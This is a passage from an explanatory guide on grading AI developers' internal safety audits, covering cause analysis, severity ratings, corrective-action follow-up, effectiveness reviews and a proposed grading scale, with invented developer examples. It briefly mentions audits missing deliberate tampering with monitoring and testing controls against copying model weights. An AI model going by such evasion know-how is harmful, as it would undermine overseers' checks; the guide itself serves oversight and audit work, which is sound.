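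In the case of Environment 7, an investigator could blame the engineer who forgot the connection, the manager who set no automatic end date for exceptions, whoever wrote the weekly program, or the executive who understaffed the infrastructure team. All four explanations might be true, but the one the investigator writes on the form determines who has to change something.

Dekker and Pitzer especially criticize explanations based on a failure to follow procedures. People also depart from procedures when nothing goes wrong, so the departure alone does not explain an accident. An assessor who reads "engineer did not follow procedure" can ask how often other engineers do the same. At the invented developer, nine of 20 exceptions overran, so a warning to one engineer would do little good.

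They also question whether minor incidents and major accidents have the same causes. They cite a study of Finnish construction and manufacturing from 1977 to 1991, in which construction sites that reported fewer incidents had higher death rates (a correlation of −0.82). This is weak evidence about causes, because dangerous sites may report less. At Davis-Besse, the minor and major events did share a cause, since boric acid corroded both the valve's nuts and the reactor's lid.

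An assessor can accept much of this criticism and still grade the analysis of causes by asking for several contributing causes instead of one root cause, with evidence and an action for each. The NRC's procedure already refers to "root and contributing causes" for its more serious findings. For environment 7, the list might look like this.

| Contributing cause | Evidence | Action |
|---|---|---|
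| Temporary exceptions had no automatic end date | Nine of 20 overran | The firewall closes each exception after 24 hours |
| The weekly program read the template | It reported a pass while the connection was open | The program tries to reach an outside website |
| Nobody read the alerts | The mailbox had unread alerts from July onwards | The engineer on duty receives the alerts |
| Auditors relied on the program's report | The auditors' working papers from December | Auditors try the connection themselves |

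For each listed cause, the assessor asks whether the fault would have been less likely, or noticed sooner, without that cause. A cause that fails this test does not belong on the list. The assessor also checks that each corrective action addresses the cause it is listed against. A training course, for example, would not correct a program that reads the wrong file. Finding out whether the actions worked requires a separate, later test.

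People who list several causes may still leave out one that reflects badly on senior management. The table above includes no causes related to staffing. The assessor can ask which causes the staff considered and rejected, and speak to the engineer who opened the connection. If the engineer says that three people maintained all 14 environments and had no time to review exceptions, the developer should add understaffing as a cause or explain in writing why it did not contribute.

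A developer can list a dozen causes and act only on the easy ones, so the assessor should identify any causes that have no corrective action and ask who decided not to address them.

### Checking severity ratings

A finding's severity rating often determines how much analysis it receives and whether the board learns of it. Suppose a "high" finding at the second invented developer delays a model's release until engineers repair the fault, while a "medium" finding gives them 90 days to repair it. A manager with a release in two weeks has a strong reason to argue for "medium".

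Written criteria make such arguments harder to win. In a guide, the Institute of Internal Auditors (2025) tells auditors to use well-defined criteria to determine the significance or priority of findings. A developer might rate a finding as high if a model could have caused serious harm outside the company, whether or not it did. Without "whether or not it did", staff could rate environment 7 as low because the two models happened to only download software.

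The assessor can then test for pressure by rating a sample of findings without seeing the original ratings. A colleague prepares the files, removing each finding's rating, due date and later history. The assessor should work from the auditor's first notes, not the final report. The files should include only what the developer knew when it set the rating, since later events could make the original judgement look worse than it was.

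The sample should include findings at every level of severity. If the assessor chose only findings that the developer had given the lowest rating, the assessor could disagree only by rating them higher, so every disagreement would make the developer look lenient.

Suppose the assessor draws 15 findings at random from those that could have delayed a release, and 15 from the rest.

| | Developer's rating lower than the assessor's | Same rating | Developer's rating higher |
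|---|---|---|---|
| Could have delayed a release | 8 | 7 | 0 |
| Other findings | 1 | 12 | 2 |
| Total | 9 | 19 | 2 |

Some disagreement is normal because ratings involve judgement, so the assessor looks at its direction. If the two sides differed only by chance, each of the 11 disagreements would be equally likely to go either way. The probability that the developer's rating would be the lower one in at least nine of them is

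[C(11, 9) + C(11, 10) + C(11, 11)] / 2¹¹ = 67 / 2,048 ≈ 0.03.

This makes chance an unlikely explanation, but the assessor might be stricter than the developer in general. If so, the developer's ratings for the other findings should also tend to be lower than the assessor's. They are lower for one and higher for two, so general strictness does not explain the gap.

The remaining gap suggests pressure but does not prove it, because the developer's staff may have known about a second safeguard that the auditor's notes did not mention. The assessor should compare the reasons for both ratings in each of the eight cases, preferably with a second person who has also rated the findings blind. If the developer recorded no reasons, nobody can defend the original rating, and the assessor should mark the analysis down for that alone.

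If the higher rating stands, the developer should correct the label and also do the analysis that a "high" finding requires, because the lower rating may be why nobody looked for the same fault in other systems.

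## Grading corrective action and follow-up

A complete analysis names an action for each cause of a finding. The assessor must then check whether anyone carried out the actions and whether the fault stopped. Auditors warned the companies before two well-known disasters, but the companies did not act in time.

### Piper Alpha and Texas City

In 1983, auditors examined the fire pumps on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea. The crew switched the pumps to manual when divers were in the water, because a pump that started automatically might suck a diver into its intake. The auditors recommended leaving the pumps on automatic unless divers were working near the intakes. Five years later, the platform exploded. HSM's *Why safety audits fail* recounts that the pumps were on manual and the staff could not reach the controls to start them. The disaster killed 167 people. Nobody can know how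 many would have survived if the pumps had started, but the company could have changed the routine at any time in the five years after the audit.

At the Texas City refinery in March 2005, workers pumped flammable liquid into a tower for over three hours without draining any. The liquid overflowed through a vent stack, and the vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. Gyenes (2021), in *Learning from major incidents related to process safety audits*, lists the earlier warnings. Between 1994 and 2004, the refinery had eight serious incidents involving blowdown drums, the equipment that took the overflow, and did not report or investigate them effectively. In 2003 and again in 2004, external auditors criticised its system for investigating incidents. Another external auditor wrote that management was not robustly addressing issues raised by inspectors and auditors, or ensuring that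 corrective actions would prevent a repeat. A few months before the explosion, an internal report warned of casualties within 12 to 18 months.

BP, which ran the refinery, mostly used its audits to check compliance, but some auditors had noticed that the refinery did not follow up on their findings. Such a finding deserves higher priority than most, because fixing every other problem depends on follow-up.

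Gyenes does not say what managers decided about each warning, so readers cannot tell which warnings they rejected and which they forgot. An AI developer's records should make this clear to an assessor.

### Five stages and the evidence for each

In March, the second invented developer's auditor discovered that test environment 7 could reach the internet. The developer planned four corrective actions, one of which was to have the firewall close every temporary exception after 24 hours. The table shows what an assessor should look for at each stage of that action.

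| Stage | Good evidence | Evidence that is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Owner and date | A named engineer who has the authority to change the firewall, and a date that reflects the risk | "Infrastructure team, ongoing" |
| Implementation | The assessor opens an exception, and the firewall closes it 24 hours later | A ticket that says "done" |
| Deferral, if there is one | A signed decision with reasons, and an interim safeguard that the assessor can test | A new due date |
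| Closure | Someone who does not run the firewall compares the change with the original finding | The owner closes the ticket |
| Effectiveness review | Months later, somebody repeats a test chosen in advance, and no environment reaches the internet without approval | "No further issues reported" |

It is easy to spot when a corrective action has no owner. HSM describes expensively bound audit reports with empty columns for responsibility, deadline and sign-off. Even a named owner may lack the power to act. *The problem with root cause analysis*, a critique of how hospitals investigate serious incidents, notes that actions are especially likely to change little when senior managers neither help write them nor support them.

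Some causes also lie outside the organisation. A hospital does not directly control its equipment suppliers, for example, but investigators may assign responsibility to the hospital instead of the supplier. The invented developer has the same difficulty with its contractor, whose copy of the test environment was also open to the internet. The developer's engineers cannot change the contractor's firewall, but the developer can stop sending models to the contractor until a test shows that the environment is closed, and one of its staff can own that action.

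To grade implementation, an assessor needs to see the changed system, because planned changes are often not made. The same critique cites estimates that hospitals implement between 45 and 70 percent of the actions their investigations recommend. Safety+Health's *DOL OIG to OSHA* describes a review by the US Labor Department's inspector general of citations issued by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces workplace safety law. In about 16 percent of cited cases in fiscal year 2015, OSHA had not ensured that the employer made an adequate and timely correction. Hospitals and workplaces are very different from AI developers, so these percentages are weak evidence of how often a developer fails to act. They are still a reason for an assessor not to assume that an agreed action took place.

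Installed equipment may not protect anyone. Gyenes describes a chemical plant where a release of toxic gas killed four workers in 2014. In 2007, an external auditor had found the plant's gas detectors in conformance simply because they existed. The detectors were in alarm on the day of the release, but the plant had set them to go off above the recommended exposure ceiling, and nobody passed the alarms on to the workers. If a developer's corrective action is "install monitoring", the assessor should trigger an alert and see who responds.

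Deferring a fix can be the right decision. Suppose the invented developer needs new firewall software before exceptions can expire automatically, and installing it during an evaluation might open other connections. The developer could reasonably wait until June if an engineer tries to reach an outside website from all 14 environments every morning until then. The assessor can check the results of these tests. The interim safeguard should also have an end date, because otherwise the daily tests may become a permanent substitute for the fix.

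Staff also need a reason to cancel an action. Gyenes says that a list of actions is useful only if staff carry them out or document good reasons for not doing so. The assessor should check who accepted the remaining risk and whether that person would have had to pay for the repair.

The wording of a corrective action may have changed by the time it is closed. The invented developer had planned to send the firewall's alerts to the engineer on duty. By May, the entry read "Engineers made aware of the alerts", and a manager closed it after sending everyone a reminder. The new wording was accurate, but the alerts still went to the mailbox nobody read. Whoever closes a finding should therefore check the repair against the auditor's original description of the problem. An internal auditor can do this without losing independence, as long as they did not design the repair.

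### The NRC's criteria and warning signs

The NRC's criteria for corrective action follow similar stages. A nuclear plant should schedule and complete each action as promptly as the problem's importance to safety warrants. If staff defer or cancel an action, they should evaluate the consequences and consider temporary protection or another remedy. The completed work must address the problem originally observed. For the most serious problems, the plant must also track the actions meant to prevent a repeat until they are complete, review whether they worked, and develop new ones where appropriate.

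For the most serious problems, as with identification and evaluation, individual examples can count against the plant. These include an action that nobody tracked, an effectiveness review that nobody carried out, and a review that revealed a weakness but led to no action. For lesser problems, inspectors look for repetition, such as equipment that fails repeatedly because staff scheduled repairs too late, or repeated deferrals that nobody evaluated and that left the plant without protection. Staff may also repeatedly fail to notice that a completed action did not fix the problem.

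When inspectors discover a problem themselves, they ask whether the plant had already tried to fix it. An AI developer's assessor can ask the same about every fault, since a failed earlier fix suggests that the developer misunderstood the cause or never tested whether the fix worked.

Another NRC warning sign, specific to audits, is that the plant has failed "to identify, implement and track corrective actions" resulting from them. A developer could fail at any of the three. Its auditors might report a fault for which nobody proposes an action. Engineers might agree to an action and never start it. Or they might do the work without recording it, so the next team to rebuild the system removes the repair without knowing what it was for.

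These criteria leave a lot to judgement. "In proportion to the problem's significance" sets no deadline, so a plant and its inspectors can disagree about whether four months is prompt. An assessor of an AI developer has fewer cases to compare than the NRC, so they should ask the developer to set maximum times for corrective action at each level of severity before the findings arrive. The assessor can then check the records to see whether an action was late.

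### Strong and weak actions

Healthcare investigators commonly rank corrective actions by how much they depend on people remembering and paying attention. Changes to equipment or processes that make a mistake impossible or harmless rank highest. Checklists, software prompts and extra staff rank in the middle because they make mistakes less likely but still rely on somebody responding. Training, reminders, warning signs and new written policies rank lowest because they leave the hazard in place and rely on people being more careful.

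| Strength | Example from a hospital | Example from an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | A connector that fits only the correct tube | The firewall closes exceptions by itself |
| Intermediate | A checklist before surgery | A program finds open connections and alerts an engineer |
| Weak | A poster about double-checking | An email reminding engineers to close exceptions |

*The problem with root cause analysis* illustrates the difference with a real case. A patient received the wrong lens in a routine cataract operation. Investigators found that two lenses had been in the operating room and that the double check had failed. The hospital wrote a protocol stressing the surgeon's responsibility for choosing the lens, trained staff, improved its documentation and put up a poster about double checks. A year later, another surgeon at the same hospital implanted the wrong lens in another patient,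 this time after personally picking it.

The hospital could have reported all of those actions as complete. None of them kept the second lens out of the room, although the investigators had named its presence as a cause. The protocol also relied more on the surgeon, who then made the next mistake. One recurrence shows that the hazard was still there, but it does not prove that the actions had no effect, because nobody knows how many errors they prevented.

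According to the same critique, the available evidence points to an "endemic tendency" among investigators to settle for administrative solutions such as reminders, instead of fixing poorly designed technology or defective systems. The critique gives several reasons. Local teams often lack expertise in designing controls. They work to strict deadlines, so finishing the report can become the goal. They may also stop at a cause that suits everybody and leave out remedies that seem beyond the organisation's power.

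There is less evidence for the ranking itself. According to the critique, few studies have examined which actions work in healthcare, and a hierarchy of controls is an idea that researchers could evaluate. An assessor should therefore treat the ranking as a presumption that the developer can rebut. For example, if new staff left connections open because nobody had told them the rule, training addresses the cause. A reminder can also be sensible for the fortnight before engineers finish a stronger fix.

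A strong action can also move the risk somewhere else, which researchers call risk migration. When the invented developer's firewall began closing exceptions after 24 hours, engineers whose jobs ran longer started creating permanent rules instead. The temporary exceptions now looked perfect, but the environments could still reach the internet.

The assessor should record both how strong each corrective action is and whether it was completed, because neither guarantees the other. In the invented example, the developer's tracker shows in September that all four actions for environment 7 are closed, and the assessor tests each one.

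| Planned action | What staff did | What the assessor found | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firewall closes each exception after 24 hours | Installed the change in June, with daily checks until then | A test exception closed on time, but engineers had created three permanent rules to get round the limit | Partial |
| The weekly program tries to reach an outside website | Changed the program in April | The program detected a connection that the assessor had opened | Good |
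| The engineer on duty receives the alerts | Sent a reminder to read the mailbox | A test alert lay unread for nine days | Poor |
| Auditors try the connection themselves | Changed the checklist in May | The August working papers record attempts from all 14 environments | Good |

The weekly program is only intermediate in strength because an engineer has to respond when it finds something. It still earns a good grade because it does what the analysis called for and backs up the firewall. The reminder is weak and differs from the planned action, so the developer should reopen that entry.

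The assessor can also sort all the actions from a year's audits by what they changed. If 26 of 40 completed actions changed only a policy, a form or a training course, 65 percent left the technical systems as they were. *Weighing the pig never made it heavier* (Blewett and O'Keeffe, 2011) lists "paperwork for the sake of the audit" as one way workplace safety audits fail. A high share of such actions is a reason to look more closely, but it does not prove that the actions were poor. For example, a new rule that no model leaves the company without the safety team's signature changes only a policy, but it may be the developer's most important control if people obey it.

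### Designing an effectiveness review

Before staff make a change, they should write down how they will judge it: what they will measure, how often the fault occurred before, how long the review will last and what result would count as failure. If they decide this afterwards, they can choose the period that makes the change look best. A team that has one fault in the first month and none in the next two might call the first month a settling-in period and report two clean months.

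The measure should track the harm itself. In environment 7, the number of exceptions past their end date would fall to zero after the firewall change, but that count would leave out the permanent rules. A count of environments that reach the internet without approval would include connections made through those rules, because it does not depend on how the engineers made the connection.

The length of the review depends on how often the fault used to occur. Suppose that monitoring of a model used inside the company had been failing about once a month, at random times. If r is the average number of faults per month and t the length of the review in months, the chance of seeing no fault even though nothing has changed is

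P(no fault) = e^(−rt).

With r = 1 and t = 1, the chance of a clean month after a useless repair is e⁻¹, or about 37 percent, so a clean month is weak evidence that the repair worked. The chance falls to 14 percent for two clean months and 5 percent for three. In general, the clean period has to last about three times the average gap between faults to bring the chance down to 5 percent.

| How often the fault occurred before | Chance of a clean month if nothing changed | Clean period that brings the chance to 5% |
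|---|---|---|
| Once a week | 1% | 3 weeks |
| Once a month | 37% | 3 months |
| Once a quarter | 72% | 9 months |
| Once a year | 92% | 3 years |

The fault rate before the repair is an estimate, so the fault-free period afterward must be somewhat longer than if the rate were known exactly. Suppose the developer counted six faults in the six months before the repair and none in the three months after it. The assessor can calculate how likely this pattern would be if the repair had done nothing. Each fault would then have had a two-thirds chance of falling in the first six of the nine months, so the chance that all six did is (2/3)⁶, or about 9 percent. Bringing that below 5 percent would take nearly four months without a fault.

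The calculation assumes that faults occur independently and that people notice them as often as before. A quarter without reported faults is weaker evidence of improvement if faults come in bursts, and may be no evidence if the engineer who used to report them has left. A team that runs half as many evaluations also has half as many chances to go wrong. Counting those chances instead of months avoids this problem. For example, nine of the invented developer's 20 exceptions had overrun, so 55 percent ended on time. If nothing had changed, the probability of six in a row ending on time would be 0.55⁶, or about 3 percent.

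Timing can also make a repair look more effective than it was. Managers often act after an unusually bad month, and the next month would probably have been better even without the repair. The starting rate should come from a long period, such as the previous year, rather than from the weeks that prompted the repair.

If a fault occurs during the review, the entry should stay open while somebody examines the fault, because the developer claimed to have removed the cause and at least one cause remains. The repair may still have helped. If it cut the rate from one fault a month to one every three months, the chance of at least one fault in a three-month review would still be 63 percent.

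Some faults are too rare or too serious for a reviewer to judge a repair by waiting to see whether it fails. If a developer has repaired the controls that protect its model weights, for example, the reviewer has to test them directly, such as by trying to copy a dummy file, and repeat the attempt by other routes and after later changes to the network.

### Correcting a model

Engineers have to judge a repair to a model mostly by how the model responds to tests, which makes the choice of tests especially important. They cannot yet read a model's weights well enough to confirm that they have removed a behaviour, whereas they can read a firewall rule and see what it blocks.

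Suppose testers write 400 prompts that ask a model for help with a cyberattack, and the model complies with 40 of them. Engineers then train it on all 400 prompts, each paired with a refusal. When the testers run the prompts again, the model refuses every one. It may have learned to refuse such requests in general or only those 400, and repeating the same test cannot show which.

The review therefore needs prompts that were not used in the repair. Somebody outside the engineering team should write them, preferably before the retraining starts, and keep them from the engineers. If the model still complied with 10 percent of such prompts, it would have just under a 5 percent chance (0.9²⁹) of refusing 29 in a row. Those 29 refusals would be good evidence of an improvement, but a model that complied with 1 percent of prompts would produce them about three-quarters of the time. Even a 1 percent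 failure rate could be far too high for a service with millions of users, and it takes about 300 prompts to bring the chance of a perfect score at that rate below 5 percent.

The prompts also have to differ from one another, because 300 rewordings of one question are closer to one test than to 300, and real attackers will look for the approaches that the testers left out. Once engineers have seen the hidden prompts and trained on the failures, the next review needs a new set. The reviewer should also check for migrated risk, where fixing one problem creates another. For example, a model that refuses every question about security is useless to the people who defend computer systems.

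Retraining does not fit easily into the healthcare ranking because it does not depend on anyone's memory but does not make the harm impossible either. Gomez and colleagues point out that the refusals and classifiers developers rely on have measurable failure rates. If a model under test contacts outside servers, training it not to do so is weaker than cutting the connection, which prevents contact even if the model attempts it. For a model that gives dangerous answers to the public, the only comparable fixes may be withdrawing it or limiting who can use it. Otherwise, the developer has to combine several imperfect safeguards and test them together.

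A repair to one model may also be missing from the next, because a successor trained from scratch does not inherit the weights that the engineers changed. A later update to the same model could also weaken the refusals while improving something else. The closure entry should therefore name what the developer tested, as in this invented example: "Closed for model B, version 3, with output filter 12. Not tested on the smaller version or on the internal version without filters. Reopen for any new model, further training or change to the filter." If the entry is only "Closed", people may assume that it covers every model the developer runs.

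Frequent releases make long reviews difficult. Confirming the fix for a fault that occurred once a month takes about 90 days without a recurrence, which is most of the roughly 110 days that Gomez and colleagues give for the gap between major models. For a fault that occurred once a quarter, it takes nine months, and two newer models may have been released by then. The developer can keep counting across models if they have the same users and tasks, but a clean record across three models is weak evidence about any one of them. For most faults in a model's behaviour, running a fresh set of unseen tests before each release is more useful than waiting.

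Gomez and colleagues rate the speed at which assurance expires as high for models, medium for the surrounding systems and low for governance. They do not give periods, so a developer has to set its own. The closure of a finding about refusals might expire at the next release, and the closure of one about access controls after a year. Governance usually changes slowly, so the closure of a finding about who can stop a release might last longer. But a board can remove a safety committee's veto in one meeting, so that closure should expire early if the company reorganises.

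Retesting takes time. Gyenes warns that overly frequent audits can make people resent the process and eventually ignore its findings, and she proposes a site audit every five years. That interval would span many generations of AI models. A developer can reduce the burden by automating routine retests and reserving interviews and manual attacks for serious findings.

### Misleading closure figures

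Boards often receive figures for the share of findings closed and the average number of days taken to close them, but staff can improve both figures without fixing anything.

Suppose a developer has 40 findings. Staff closed 30 minor ones after 20 days each. The other ten are serious, and each has been open for 400 days. The closure rate is 75 percent. The average time to close is only 20 days, because it leaves out findings that are still open. The table shows how these figures change under different choices.

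| What staff do next | Closure rate | Average days to close | Serious problems that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75% | 20 | 10 |
| Split each minor finding into two entries | 86% | 20 | 10 |
| Merge the serious findings into one "improvement programme" | 97% | 20 | 10 |
| Repair all ten serious problems | 100% | 115 | 0 |

Splitting and merging entries improves the reported closure rate but changes nothing else. Repairing the serious problems raises the average time to close from 20 days to 115, so a manager whose bonus depended on that average would be better off leaving them unrepaired. Staff can also close an entry once they have written a plan or raised a ticket with another team, which counts as a success in both figures.

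Blewett and O'Keeffe call a related problem "goal displacement of audit scoring", meaning that people work towards the score and lose sight of safety. Allford notes that scores often produce more argument than insight because rewards for individuals and sites depend on them, and that reducing an audit to one number can hinder an organisation that wants to learn.

The age of open actions is harder to improve without doing the work. In the example, it immediately shows that ten serious findings have been open for 400 days. Staff could reset the age by closing an old entry and opening a new one for the same problem, so it should run from the day the auditor first reported the problem. The board should see the oldest actions as well as the average, because many new minor findings can bring the average down while old actions stay open.

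The number of reopened findings shows how often findings were closed too early only if staff retest them after closure. Suppose a developer closed 60 findings, retested five of them and reopened two. Those two are 3 percent of the closed findings but 40 percent of those retested. If the developer had retested none, the absence of reopened findings would not be evidence that its repairs last. The report should therefore give the number of retests next to the number of reopened findings.

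The board wants to know whether the same faults came back, and the recurrence rate is the figure that comes closest to showing this. To count recurrences, staff have to search earlier records for each new finding, because the same fault may have been described differently before. For about 67 of 200 sampled OSHA citations, the Labor Department's inspector general found no evidence that staff had searched the employer's history for previous violations. A developer that skips this search will record every recurrence as a new finding and report a recurrence rate of zero. The assessor can test the figure by taking a dozen recent findings and looking for earlier versions of each in the audits of the previous two or three years.

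## Setting the overall grade, with a worked example

After tracing a sample of findings, an assessor knows how well staff analysed each one, whether they carried out the corrective action and whether anyone checked that it worked. But a board will usually want a single judgement of the whole audit. Regulators and researchers express such judgements in several ways, which measure different things.

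### Written conclusions at the NRC

NRC inspectors use written conclusions, not scores, to assess how well a nuclear plant finds and fixes its problems. They write separate conclusions on how the plant identifies problems, how it evaluates them and what corrective action it takes, and give their reasons. They also name the documents they read and the standards they applied. A negative conclusion should include examples of poor performance. Any other conclusion needs only a brief statement of its basis and the material reviewed. Readers can check this reasoning, but prose makes it hard to compare two plants, or one plant over several years.

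*Reactor Oversight Process*, an article from the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, says the NRC gave reactors letter grades in the 1970s. The lowest was C, which meant acceptable performance. Three Mile Island received B's before one of its reactors melted down in 1979. A scale whose lowest grade means "acceptable" gives inspectors no way to record that a plant has failed, though one bad result does not discredit grading itself.

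After the accident, the NRC adopted a system of numerical scores. Assessors covered four to seven broad areas every 18 to 24 months. Lochbaum (2014), in *Nuclear Power Safety Report Cards*, objects that this gave them so much material that they could easily pick a few examples to support what they already believed. The NRC (1996) acknowledged that plant operators had raised concerns about the scores for more than seven years, but each time the commissioners decided that the benefits outweighed any side effects. The NRC replaced the system in April 2000. According to its document explaining the new assessment programme, the NRC wanted the programme to reach objective conclusions and lead to predictable action.

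Lochbaum's objection also applies to written conclusions, because inspectors choose the examples that support them. An assessor who draws findings at random has less freedom to pick examples that fit a conclusion.

### Maturity levels on Britain's railways

The Office of Rail and Road (ORR), which regulates safety on Britain's railways, uses levels instead. Its *Risk Management Maturity Model* (2019), known as RM3, describes five levels for each of 26 criteria, from leadership to emergency planning. Auditing and corrective action are separate criteria, so a company can do well on one and badly on the other.

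| Level | Audit | Corrective action |
|---|---|---|
| Ad-hoc | Audits "only completed to satisfy a requirement" | "little or no change" |
| Managed | Some departments audited, "but not all" | Actions "rarely address underlying causes" |
| Standardised | Results "acted upon and tracked through to completion" | "all actions are tracked to closure" |
| Predictable | Audits follow each change to a process | Actions "verified and validated proportionately" |
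| Excellence | "a high level of assurance across the organisation" | "demonstrable improvements to risk management" |

Corrective actions don't have to be verified until the fourth level, so a company could reach the third by tracking every action to closure, even if nobody knows whether the actions worked.

The levels also depend heavily on consistency. Crossrail, the project that built a new railway under London, summarised the lowest level as "different each time" and the highest as "consistently and systematically done". But a developer that answers every finding with a reminder email is consistent even if the emails don't fix the problems, so the NRC's focus on results is closer to what a board needs here.

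For each criterion, an RM3 assessor chooses the level that most of the evidence supports. If seven departments are at Standardised and three at Ad-hoc, the result is Standardised, even if one of the three protects the company's most dangerous equipment. ORR tells assessors to consider whether they have enough evidence, how good and recent it is, and whether different sources agree. Poor document control at one small depot, for example, may be weak evidence about thirty larger ones.

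ORR warns organisations never to combine the 26 results into an overall level. It says RM3 "is not an audit or compliance tool" and that its value lies in the discussion of each criterion. When ORR revised the model in 2019, it moved some evidence to higher or lower levels, so a company's level could change even if nothing about the company had changed.

### Compliance reviews and assurance levels for AI

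*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways an outside reviewer could judge whether an AI developer follows its own safety framework.

The reviewer can grade each commitment as written, for example as "compliant", "partially-compliant" or "noncompliant". This takes little effort and is easy to understand, but it gives vague grades for vague commitments.

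Alternatively, the developer can turn the commitments into controls that a reviewer can check with yes-or-no questions. One of their examples concerns the safety case, the documented argument that a model is safe enough to use. The objective is to keep it accurate after the model's release, and the controls include naming two people to monitor it and reviewing the possible threats every quarter. These controls are easier to check than the original promise and show staff what to improve. But every answer could be "yes" while the safety case is wrong, because the two people may miss an important change.

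The third option is a maturity scale. For example, a developer that has committed to forecasting dangerous capabilities is at the lowest level if it makes few or no forecasts. At the middle level, it makes forecasts consistently and managers use them in their decisions. At the highest level, its forecasts are consistently as accurate as those of the best human forecasters. Companies often set the middle level as their target, and a reviewer checks whether each process reaches it. Homewood and colleagues expect this option to be expensive to create and maintain, and warn that it may overemphasise improving processes when a single fix would do.

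All three options measure compliance with a framework, and none directly grades an internal audit. Homewood and colleagues treat the framework's adequacy as a separate question.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for external audits of developers. The levels indicate how confident an auditor is in a conclusion, so an audit could in principle reach a high AAL while concluding that a company's safeguards are very poor.

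| Level | Duration | Rough cost | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–600,000 | Differences between the documents and what staff do |
| AAL-2 | Months | $1 million or more | Problems outside the sampled areas, and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
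| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Completely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, they considered the top two levels not yet feasible. They call their cost estimates very uncertain.

"AAL-2" describes how hard the external auditor looked and how much the company had to show, though a board could easily mistake it for a good mark. The levels do help decide how much access an assessor needs. An auditor at AAL-1 takes most of what the company says at face value, so they cannot tell whether staff made the repairs they recorded. To grade corrective action, an assessor needs the kind of direct evidence that Brundage and colleagues expect at AAL-2.

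### A five-level scale for internal audits

None of these approaches gives a board a single grade for an internal audit. The scale below is a new one built from them. No regulator has adopted it, and nobody has tested it on real audits. It takes its sequence of stages from the NRC and its described levels from RM3. Each finding passes or fails each test, as in the control option of Homewood and colleagues. The assessor states confidence separately from the grade, following Brundage and colleagues.

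| Level | Description | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Checks not done | The auditor skipped planned checks without a recorded reason, or the records are false |
| 1 | Checks done and recorded | The auditor's notes cover every planned check, and the assessor gets the same results by repeating some of them |
| 2 | Findings analysed | The file gives reasons for the severity rating, evidence for the causes, and the results of a search for the same fault elsewhere |
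| 3 | Causes corrected and tracked | The assessor sees each cause's correction working in the live system, and the records name its owner and explain any delay |
| 4 | Effects verified and lessons returned to the checklist | A test that staff chose in advance shows that the fault has stopped, and the checklist now includes an item that would detect it |

A grade of level 2 or above requires that at least 90 percent of a random sample of findings meet the requirements of that level and every level below it. The assessor traces all high-severity findings separately, and every one must pass. The 90 percent threshold is a judgement, so the assessor and the board should agree on it before anyone draws the sample.

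A later stage cannot make up for a missing earlier one, because each stage depends on those before it. If staff never found the cause of a fault, they cannot know whether their repair removed it. A test may show that the fault has stopped on one server, but nobody will have checked the other twenty.

The scale conflicts with ORR's warning about overall levels. That warning makes sense for RM3, because its 26 criteria are largely separate subjects and an average of leadership and emergency planning has no clear meaning. The stages of an audit, however, form a sequence, so a single level can show how far the findings got. It still leaves out a lot, so the board should also see the result for each stage.

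An audit that recorded no findings can't fail on analysis or corrective action, because there is nothing to analyze or correct. It should stay at level 1 unless planted faults or repeated checks show that the auditor would probably have noticed a problem. The scale also doesn't judge the checklist, so the assessor should list any gaps in it next to the grade.

### The worked example

A third invented developer planned 120 checks last year. Its internal auditors carried out all of them and recorded 60 findings, and staff have closed all 60. The board's dashboard shows 100 percent for both checks and closures. The assessor repeats a dozen of the checks, gets the same results and accepts that the audit has reached level 1.

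The assessor then draws 23 closed findings at random. If a tenth of all closures were false, a sample of this size would probably include at least one of them. For each finding, the assessor reads the analysis, tests the corrective action in the live system and looks for evidence that it worked.

| Adequate analysis | Implemented action | Verified effect | Findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 6 |
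| Yes | Yes | No | 3 |
| Yes | No | No | 3 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| No | Yes | No | 6 |
| No | No | No | 3 |
| 12 of 23 | 17 of 23 | 8 of 23 | 23 |

In the two findings with a verified effect but no adequate analysis, staff deleted an unapproved account and later confirmed it had not come back. They never asked who had created it or whether other systems had similar accounts. In six more, engineers changed something without finding out why the fault had occurred, and nobody tested the change. Staff closed another three with no adequate analysis and no action.

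The developer's head of audit proposes setting the grade by averaging four percentages. The auditors carried out 100 percent of the checks. Of the sampled findings, 52 percent had an adequate analysis, 74 percent had an implemented action and 35 percent had a verified effect. The average is 65 percent, which seems like a modest pass.

The average gives too much credit for easy stages. A developer that carried out every check and then ignored every finding would still score 25 percent. If the developer in the example counted "findings entered in the tracker" as a fifth stage, at 100 percent, its average would rise to 72 percent although nothing had improved. The separate stage figures also don't show how many findings passed every stage. With 12, 17 and 8 passes out of 23, anywhere from none to eight findings could have passed all three. To find the actual number, the assessor needs to record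 each finding's results across the stages.

Six findings passed every stage, or 26 percent. Because this comes from a sample, the assessor adds a 95 percent Wilson interval, which is more reliable for small samples than the usual "plus or minus" formula. With p for the share that passed, n for the sample size and z = 1.96, the limits are

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

For p = 6/23 and n = 23, this gives about 13 to 46 percent, which means that about 8 to 28 of the 60 findings went through every stage properly. The true range is a little narrower, because the formula assumes a very large number of findings and the assessor has already seen 23 of the 60.

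The audit stays at level 1 because only 52 percent of the sampled findings had an adequate analysis, far below the 90 percent that level 2 requires. Sampling error does not plausibly explain the gap, since the interval for that figure runs from 33 to 71 percent. Actions were implemented for 74 percent of the findings, but this cannot raise the level because only nine of those 17 findings also had an adequate analysis. Any threshold above 52 percent would give the same result.

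The assessor sends the board this verdict:

Although the auditors carried out all 120 checks, the internal audit is at level 1 of 4 because only six of 23 closed findings chosen at random had an adequate analysis, an implemented action and evidence that the action worked. The dashboard shows 100 percent because staff marked all 60 findings as closed, but we estimate that between 32 and 52 of them need more work.

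The head of audit could fairly complain that a developer whose staff did nothing about their findings would also be at level 1. This is why the table of 23 findings belongs under the verdict. The table also shows the board where to start, because better analysis would raise the grade more than any number of extra repairs.

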